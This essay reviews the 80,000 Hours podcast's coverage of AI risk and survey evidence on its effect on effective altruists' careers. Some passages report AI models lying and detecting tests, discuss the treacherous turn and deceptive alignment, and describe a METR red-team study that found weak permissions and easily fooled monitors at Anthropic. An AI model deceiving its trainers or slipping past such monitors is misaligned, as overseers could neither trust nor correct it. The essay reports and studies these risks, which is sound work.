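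Bostrom and Yudkowsky often imagined one system leaping from modest ability to far beyond human level. Garfinkel expected more gradual progress, because AI had been taking over tasks one at a time and generality comes in degrees. He thought that by the time a single system could do everything a person can, the world would probably already be full of systems that were superhuman at most things, and people would have seen smaller failures. He conceded that people don't always act on warnings, citing climate change as an example. Events have borne out his points about early failures and ignored warnings. In 2026 the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio told Wiblin how much it disturbed him that models lied and could detect when people were testing them. The companies knew about this but kept building more powerful models.

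Another premise is the orthogonality thesis, that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Proponents add that people can't write down everything they value, so a very capable system will probably end up with a goal that clashes with human values. Garfinkel replied that nobody can write down what a face looks like either, yet machines learn to recognise faces. In practice, developers shape a system's abilities and goals in the same training process, so it may learn what people want as it learns to be useful. The best reply is that a model might understand perfectly what its trainers want without sharing their goals, and use that understanding to score well in training.

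The classic case also relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Garfinkel doubted that what is true of most possible designs will be true of the design we get. An airliner with 100 windows has 2^100 combinations of open and closed windows, and all but one leave a window open, yet engineers reliably build airliners with every window closed. The risk therefore depends on whether the process that produces a technology favours harmless versions. His critics can accept that and still worry, because trainers see how a model behaves but not why, so they can't check for a flaw as easily as an engineer can spot an open window. Training may also favour acquiring resources, since resources help with many tasks.

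That leads to the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Garfinkel thought developers would probably catch cruder deceptions before they faced a skilful one. His view is reasonable, but if developers train away each deception they find, they may be left with those they can't detect.

Russell and Garfinkel agreed more than their episode titles suggest. Both thought machines could learn preferences that nobody can state. Russell thought engineers would have to redesign AI for this, while Garfinkel thought ordinary machine learning might provide much of it. Training on human feedback has since partly supported Garfinkel's view, because companies no longer write the whole objective by hand. But it has not given developers a way to confirm what objective a model has learned.

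Garfinkel still considered AI safety and governance among the best things to work on. But he objected to telling people in other promising fields to switch on the grounds that AI mattered most "by such a large margin", when the newer and better arguments existed mainly as a few blog posts. Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy partly addressed this objection in 2021 with a long report that divided the case into premises and gave each a probability.

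The episode prompted a good deal of argument. Garfinkel took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in *AMA or discuss my 80k podcast episode*, where one commenter agreed that the community had deferred too readily to others on AI risk, but thought the concerns had since become more varied. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI* recommends the interview and responds with 80 minutes of video, but complains that a conversation is harder to criticise closely than an article. The complaint is fair, since the show's guests often presented arguments they had not yet written up.

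### What Olah found inside neural networks

Chris Olah's work is relevant to the weakness in Garfinkel's airliner comparison because he was trying to see what training had produced. He gave his first long interview to Wiblin in August 2021, after ten years at Google Brain, OpenAI and then Anthropic, a new company with $100 million.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up signals from the previous layer, giving some a positive weight and others a negative one. Olah looked for *features*, the things in an image or text that neurons respond to, and for *circuits*, the groups of connected features that together compute something.

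One of Olah's examples is a neuron that detects cars. He and his colleagues traced its connections back and found that it drew on separate detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows excited the neuron when they were near the top of its field of view and suppressed it when they were near the bottom, while wheels had the opposite effect. The network learned this arrangement without anyone programming it.

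His team found similar simple features in the early layers of every image classifier they examined, and he thought some of these features might also exist in the human visual cortex. In a later model, they found neurons that responded to a concept, such as romance, in both pictures and writing.

The layer after the car neuron spread its information about cars across neurons that mainly detected other things, including dogs. Researchers call this superposition, and it often makes a network hard to understand by examining one neuron at a time. From 2023, Anthropic used a second, smaller network to separate the mixed signals. In 2024 it extracted millions of features from one of its Claude models. When researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began describing itself as the bridge. In 2025 they traced how a model chose a rhyme before writing the line that led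 up to it.

This progress was faster than many sceptics expected, but nobody can yet understand a large model well enough to certify that it is safe. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, discussed the field's progress and limits in a two-part 80,000 Hours interview released in 2025. By then he had largely given up hope of reverse-engineering whole models and saw interpretability as one partial check among several.

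### Company strategy, security and the written advice

Olah thought interpretability researchers had to work with the largest models, and only a few companies could afford to build those. This is a good argument for joining Anthropic, but it also ties safety research to the success of a company competing to build more powerful systems. The same tension had come up on the show with OpenAI, and it became harder to avoid as more guests came from AI companies.

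Olah's second interview, episode 108, was about getting into machine learning research. He had left university to help defend an acquaintance against false criminal charges, never earned a degree, and got an internship at Google Brain after doing machine learning research on his own. Wiblin asked whether it would be foolhardy to copy him. Olah also said that a very thoughtful email to a researcher one doesn't know can work surprisingly well, but an average one does little.

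Two weeks later Karnofsky questioned the organisation's habit of recommending career paths. He preferred that people build an aptitude, such as managing projects or making sense of hard problems, because it would still be useful if they failed to get the job they wanted or changed their minds about which problem mattered. He also warned listeners to be very careful about following career advice from any person or website.

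Nova DasSarma, who worked on security at Anthropic, explained in June 2022 why AI companies needed people who could prevent their models from being stolen. Training a leading model could cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished model is a set of numbers that someone can copy in moments. A thief would get the model's abilities without paying to train it, and could remove any safeguards. The need for this work gave people with security skills a route into AI safety that didn't require machine learning research, which 80,000 Hours described in a career profile on information security.

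DasSarma was mainly concerned about outsiders. By 2026 companies also had to consider whether their own models might misuse their access. For the study that Cotra helped to lead, METR placed a researcher inside Anthropic for three weeks and asked him to imagine he was a malicious Claude. In May of that year, 80,000 Hours reported that he had found overly broad permissions, unmonitored cloud jobs and monitors that were trivial to fool. He also found that the models were very bad at some of the steps needed to do serious damage.

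Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, appeared on 13 December 2022. He argued that large language models do understand many things in the sense that matters most, even though they are trained mainly to predict the next word. The year's count includes his episode, but it came out two weeks after ChatGPT's release, when many listeners could test the claim for themselves.

The most important written change came in August 2022, when 80,000 Hours published Benjamin Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a new version of its main article on AI risk. Hilton relied less on a sudden leap to superintelligence than the classic arguments had. He argued that companies will probably build systems that can make and carry out plans, that these systems may have goals their designers didn't intend, that gaining power would help with many of those goals, and that competition could lead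 people to deploy the systems anyway. His argument was close to Carlsmith's. Hilton estimated that only about 400 people worldwide were working directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe, which made each additional person seem very valuable.

The interviews and articles therefore developed together, though I would not call it a planned sequence. The AI coverage widened, but the show as a whole did not shift towards AI, and listeners in 2022 still heard far more about other subjects. Staff cared about the new material, and 80,000 Hours included both Olah interviews and Karnofsky's on the most important century among the twelve releases of 2021 that had affected them most. 80,000 Hours did not put together a dedicated collection of its AI interviews until May 2023, and it published its current career reviews of AI governance and technical safety research a month later.

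## Did the show change what people in effective altruism did with their careers?

80,000 Hours expected the podcast to change careers in combination with its one-to-one advice, not through a single interview. By its account, someone listens to tens of hours of the show and gradually comes to see AI as an urgent problem. They apply for advice, and an adviser helps them choose a direction and introduces them to people in the field. One of those introductions leads to a job. In its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours predicted that the podcast's audience would "greatly expand" the number of strong applicants for advice in later years.

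The show could have affected careers by bringing people into EA, drawing existing members further in, or moving them into AI work. It seems to have introduced few people to EA, but many who were already involved said it had influenced them in an important way. It is much harder to tell how many of them it moved into AI work, because almost all the data on careers cover 80,000 Hours as a whole.

### Bringing people into the movement

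The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, an online questionnaire that EA organisations share with their audiences. Just over 2,000 people answered in 2020 and more than 3,500 in 2022. Respondents were attached enough to EA to answer a long list of questions about it, so they are unlikely to include people who heard one episode and lost interest.

The table shows how respondents described the role of 80,000 Hours, meaning all its programmes together.

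| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First heard of EA through 80,000 Hours | 12.8% | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| The same, leaving out people it referred to the survey | about 8% | – | 11.5% |
| Called it important for getting involved | about 50% | 58.0% | 59.2% |
| The same, leaving out people it referred to the survey | about 45% | – | 53.2% |

Because 80,000 Hours had referred a quarter of the 2020 respondents to the survey, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* also gives results without them. It calls this an extreme over-correction, since someone who found EA through 80,000 Hours is also likely to hear about the survey there. The true shares probably lie between the two sets of figures.

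The podcast can't explain how 80,000 Hours became such a common way into EA, because that rise began two years before the show. In its notes to the 2018 review, 80,000 Hours matched the rise to its web traffic, which took off in 2015 with a career quiz and the promotion of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, and grew again in 2016 with the career guide. In *EA Survey 2022*, Sleegers and Moss asked people who had discovered EA through 80,000 Hours how they had found the organization. The most common answer was an independent search, for example for "ethical careers".

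Podcasts brought people into EA, but mostly through Sam Harris's show. Harris interviewed MacAskill in 2020 and publicly pledged to give through Giving What We Can, an EA organisation whose members promise to donate part of their income. Of the people who got involved that year, 15.2% had first heard of EA on a podcast, and 59% of those credited Harris. In 2022 his show made up 62.6% of the podcasts that respondents named, even though Sleegers and Moss also counted people who had chosen 80,000 Hours as their answer and then mentioned its podcast. Harris accounted for roughly 145 of the more than 3,500 respondents, and all other shows together accounted for about 90. By 2024 his share had fallen to about half, and the next most commonly named shows were Tim Ferriss's, Rationally Speaking and Ezra Klein's.

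Open Philanthropy, which funded 80,000 Hours, ran a separate survey in the autumn of 2020 to learn which grants of this kind worked. Rose explained in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the foundation and its advisers invited people whose careers they expected to do an unusual amount of good, mostly in longtermist work, and that at most 217 answered any one question. About 2% had first met EA or related ideas through a podcast. Open Philanthropy found that respondents who named 80,000 Hours as their introduction always meant the website. This is weak evidence about the podcast, because the median respondent had met these ideas in 2015, before the show existed. The later EA Surveys give better evidence on this point, and their results are similar.

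Unsurprisingly, few people first heard of EA through a three-hour interview about AI alignment. Even among people who used 80,000 Hours enough to answer its 2022 survey, 61% had already heard of EA when they found the organisation.

### Drawing members further in

The best evidence for the podcast itself comes from another part of Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, in which respondents picked up to three things that had most increased their personal ability to do good. The 80,000 Hours podcast, then three years old, was picked by 20.6% of them, almost as many as picked EA books (21.5%). Personal contacts were picked by 38.7% and the 80,000 Hours website by 37.1%.

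The answers concern a person's ability to do good, not whether she changed jobs. A listener might have picked the show because it taught her to think about probabilities or choose a better charity. The question also didn't mention AI, and most episodes were about other subjects.

In 2022, 11.0% of respondents chose the podcast, or 9.3% when people whom 80,000 Hours had referred to the survey were left out. The share had halved since 2020, mostly because the new question covered only the previous 12 months. Longtermists chose the podcast more often than people focused on present-day problems. Listening may have made people longtermist, or longtermists may equally have liked a show that took their concerns seriously. The survey can't separate these explanations because it measured people's views and their choice of the podcast at the same time.

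Less engaged members also chose the podcast more often than highly engaged ones, who were more likely to name personal contacts, local groups and conferences. This fits the view that listening keeps people interested until they meet others in the movement. Some people did both at once. In *Launching a new resource*, 80,000 Hours mentioned that local groups were already using episodes for their discussions.

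Individual accounts suggest a similar role. One listener quoted in the notes to the 2018 review had already read a good deal about AI safety, but wrote that Christiano's interview "really made the ideas click" and gave them a better sense of how urgent the risk was. 80,000 Hours was hoping for this change of view. However, the comment is anonymous, the organisation chose it as an example of praise, and it contains nothing about a job.

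Habiba Islam's case is much more detailed. She attended the first 80,000 Hours presentation as an Oxford student in 2011, pledged to give away everything she earned above £25,000, and then worked for years as a barrister and consultant while following EA from a distance. In 2018 MacAskill and 80,000 Hours separately encouraged her to apply for an administrative post serving the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. She discussed it with 80,000 Hours and listened to the podcast, especially the episode with the philosopher Toby Ord on the long-run future. According to 80,000 Hours, she then decided she was happy to work on that problem and that the job suited her.

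The show's interview with Ord helped one listener make a career decision, but she had already known about EA for seven years, and two parties had already pointed her to a particular vacancy. The interview may have removed a doubt, and it's hard to say whether she would have taken the job without it. The job supported research on the long-run future, some of it on AI, but the interview was not one of the show's episodes on AI.

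### Moving people into AI work

Respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey also described what had most helped them towards longtermist work. 80,000 Hours was among the strongest influences on several measures, along with local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer. Since Open Philanthropy had chosen the respondents for their promise, this is good evidence that 80,000 Hours mattered to people who went on to do the work it recommended.

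The survey is much weaker evidence about the podcast. Rose thought most of the effects it recorded had happened between 2015 and 2018, and the show existed for only the last year and a half of that period. He also warned that the data were mainly success stories. People whom the ideas had put off entirely would not have been invited to respond.

In *Changes to the 80k podcast*, 80,000 Hours later argued for expanding the podcast team, citing Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey of what had interested people in work on global catastrophic risks. Respondents again named 80,000 Hours as a leading influence, which it took as a sign of the show's "good impact returns". This newer survey was better timed, because people who started listening in 2018 had had several years to change jobs. But some respondents may have become interested in AI after ChatGPT came out, when they had many other reasons to.

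80,000 Hours reported that 59% of respondents to its 2022 user survey put AI safety and policy among the world's most pressing problems, more than chose any other answer. There is no earlier measurement of the same people to compare this with. The organisation recruited respondents partly through two appeals on the podcast, three in its newsletter, and personal messages to people it had already helped, so regular listeners who agreed with the show's priorities were especially likely to answer.

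In the same survey, 1,021 people said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact. Staff identified 266 who had taken a different job or course of study and who said there was at least a 30% chance they wouldn't have done so without the organisation. This is a low threshold, because if all of them had been at exactly 30%, only about 80 of the changes would have been due to 80,000 Hours. Staff judged 19 cases to be the most impressive and another 69 to be moderately impressive. The changes spanned many problems besides AI, and the people who made them most often credited the website.

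### What the plan changes show

80,000 Hours had been collecting such cases for years. It called them plan changes and rated each one by how much good it expected its own contribution to do. A change rated 10 was typically someone starting graduate school to work on AI safety. A change rated 100, meant to be worth about ten of those, was typically someone who had become an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI or the Future of Humanity Institute. For the better cases, staff interviewed the person and often asked researchers in the field how promising that person was.

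The notes to the 2018 review list what people called the most important cause of their change.

| Most important cause | Changes rated 10, 2018 | Changes rated 100, 2017–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 80,000 Hours' online research | 21 | 2 |
| One-to-one advice | 12 | 5 |
| Talking to someone in the community | 2 | 4 |
| Talking informally to staff | 1 | 1 |
| Attending an event | 0 | 1 |
| Decision tool or job board | 3 | 0 |
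| Total | 39 | 13 |

Reading caused over half of the smaller changes, but 11 of the 13 people who made the largest ones named some kind of contact with another person. 80,000 Hours concluded that its most promising readers "almost always" needed such contact. The podcast doesn't appear in the list, though some people may have counted it as online research. The podcast was also very new. On average, people took about a year from joining the newsletter to report any change, and two more years to reach a rating of 100. At that pace, the podcast's first listeners would have reached 100 in mid-2020.

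The AI cases in the 2018 review follow the same pattern:

- Cullen, a law student at Harvard, was planning to donate from a corporate salary or to work on environmental or prison law. An 80,000 Hours adviser suggested AI policy in 2017 and made introductions that led to an internship and then a job at Dafoe's Center for the Governance of AI.
- Michael Page gave up law after reading an article about organisations that lacked skilled people. He later advised OpenAI on policy and then joined the Washington centre that Toner had helped to found. He thought 80,000 Hours had brought him into this kind of work about two years sooner.
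- Carina Prunkl had a doctorate in the philosophy of quantum mechanics and expected to stay in that field. She learned about AI governance from the organisation's research and applied for advice, and her adviser pointed her to a programme at the Future of Humanity Institute.
- Zac Kenton was doing a PhD in theoretical physics when he found the career guide. He later had an advising session, met several AI safety researchers through it, and became a postdoctoral researcher in machine learning at Oxford.

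None of the four accounts mentions a podcast episode. That isn't surprising for Kenton, who had decided on AI safety before the show began, or for Page, who had read his article before he moved to OpenAI. But 80,000 Hours chose these cases to illustrate its influence on AI careers, and in all of them the influence came from an article or an adviser.

80,000 Hours was confident in the podcast because many people who had already made large plan changes, or who were active in EA, said they were fans and found the show very useful. This doesn't show that the interviews had changed their careers, since many had made the change first.

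### How much of the credit belongs to an interview?

Most people who changed careers had several influences, so even perfect records would not settle how to divide the credit. 80,000 Hours illustrated the problem with an invented case, adapted here to the podcast. Suppose a listener's move into AI policy is worth 50 units of good and required both a podcast interview and an adviser. The move would not have happened without the interview, so the interview's counterfactual impact is 50. The adviser's is also 50, so the two add up to 100, although the move is worth only 50. Now suppose that either one would have been enough. Removing just one would change nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero.

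80,000 Hours kept using counterfactual impact because it knew of no better system. People rarely made a large change without talking to somebody, so the podcast was probably usually one of several influences. In that case it would be wrong to dismiss the show because people named their adviser as the main cause, or to give it full credit for everyone who had listened. People's own memories are not a reliable guide either, because a conversation that ended in a job offer is easier to recall than 40 hours of listening.

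### Why didn't a larger audience produce more plan changes?

The podcast's subscribers nearly quadrupled during 2018, but 80,000 Hours estimated in its 2020 review that it had caused fewer career plan changes in 2018 and in 2019 than in 2017. Plan changes should have risen if listening led quickly to new careers. 80,000 Hours called the result disappointing because its budget had grown. It was unsure why 2017 had been so good, but its leading guess was that rapid growth from 2015 to 2017 had reached a new audience, some of whom were ready to change careers as soon as they heard the idea.

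This counts against a large, quick effect of the podcast. It is weaker evidence against a slow one, partly because of the delays and partly because listeners who wanted advice often couldn't get it. 80,000 Hours closed applications for advice for most of 2018, and 3,800 people joined the waiting list. It invited 2,098 of them to apply, 23% did, and it put 16% of those applicants, about 77 people, in its top tier. It advised about 220 people that year. Because the advisers were fully booked and one was unexpectedly away for six months, more listeners would mainly have meant a longer waiting list.

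80,000 Hours held three times as many one-to-one advising calls in 2022 as in 2020, so a listener whom Cotra or Olah convinced in 2021 had a better chance of speaking to an adviser than one whom Christiano convinced in 2018.

### People the advice may have harmed

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that 80,000 Hours pushed people towards a few very competitive jobs and discouraged everyone else, and several people raised the same concern with the organisation directly. 80,000 Hours replied that people who answered its surveys overwhelmingly found the content motivating, even though it had asked for negative feedback. But discouraged readers are unlikely to keep visiting the site and answer its surveys.

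The AI advice gave some grounds for the worry. In early 2018, leading people in AI safety told 80,000 Hours that technical research suited only those who could get into one of the world's top three or so PhD programmes in machine learning. 80,000 Hours settled on the top ten for its career profile. Its staff had recommended a lower standard in 2017, and some people were still following that advice. 80,000 Hours wasn't sure enough of the new standard to tell them to stop, and thought their machine learning training would still be useful for engineering or AI policy. Later that year, the podcast's interview with Olsson and Ziegler described a way for strong programmers to enter the field without a PhD, so on this point the podcast probably widened people's options.

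In other respects the advice became narrower. By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours put more weight on entering a priority path directly and less on exploring or building skills that are useful anywhere. A person who followed this advice and didn't get the job had less to fall back on, and Karnofsky raised a similar objection on the show three years later. One listener had already complained that the interview with Katja Grace spent too little time on whether young people should start small research groups like hers instead of competing for prestigious posts in government and large EA organisations.

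Others objected that 80,000 Hours' introductory selection of episodes had none dedicated to animal welfare or global development. The organisation answered that it had chosen episodes to teach a way of thinking, that the first episode in the selection covered both subjects, and that it had left out biosecurity too. The audience doesn't seem to have lost interest in other causes. In the 2022 user survey, where people could choose several problems, 49% chose climate change and 47% global poverty and health.

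The figures on harm also cover the organisation as a whole, not the podcast alone. In 2020, 9.6% of EA Survey respondents said 80,000 Hours had had a negative effect on their involvement in EA. Only personal contacts were named more often, at 13.2%. Rethink Priorities suggested that people often named these two because so many had dealt with them. That is probably only part of the explanation, because a third of respondents named the charity evaluator GiveWell as a major positive influence and very few named it as a negative one.

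By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had recorded only five people whose careers it thought it had made worse, and admitted that it had probably missed others. In the 2022 user survey, 26 people said it had reduced their impact. They mostly described feeling demoralised or having chosen work that didn't suit them.
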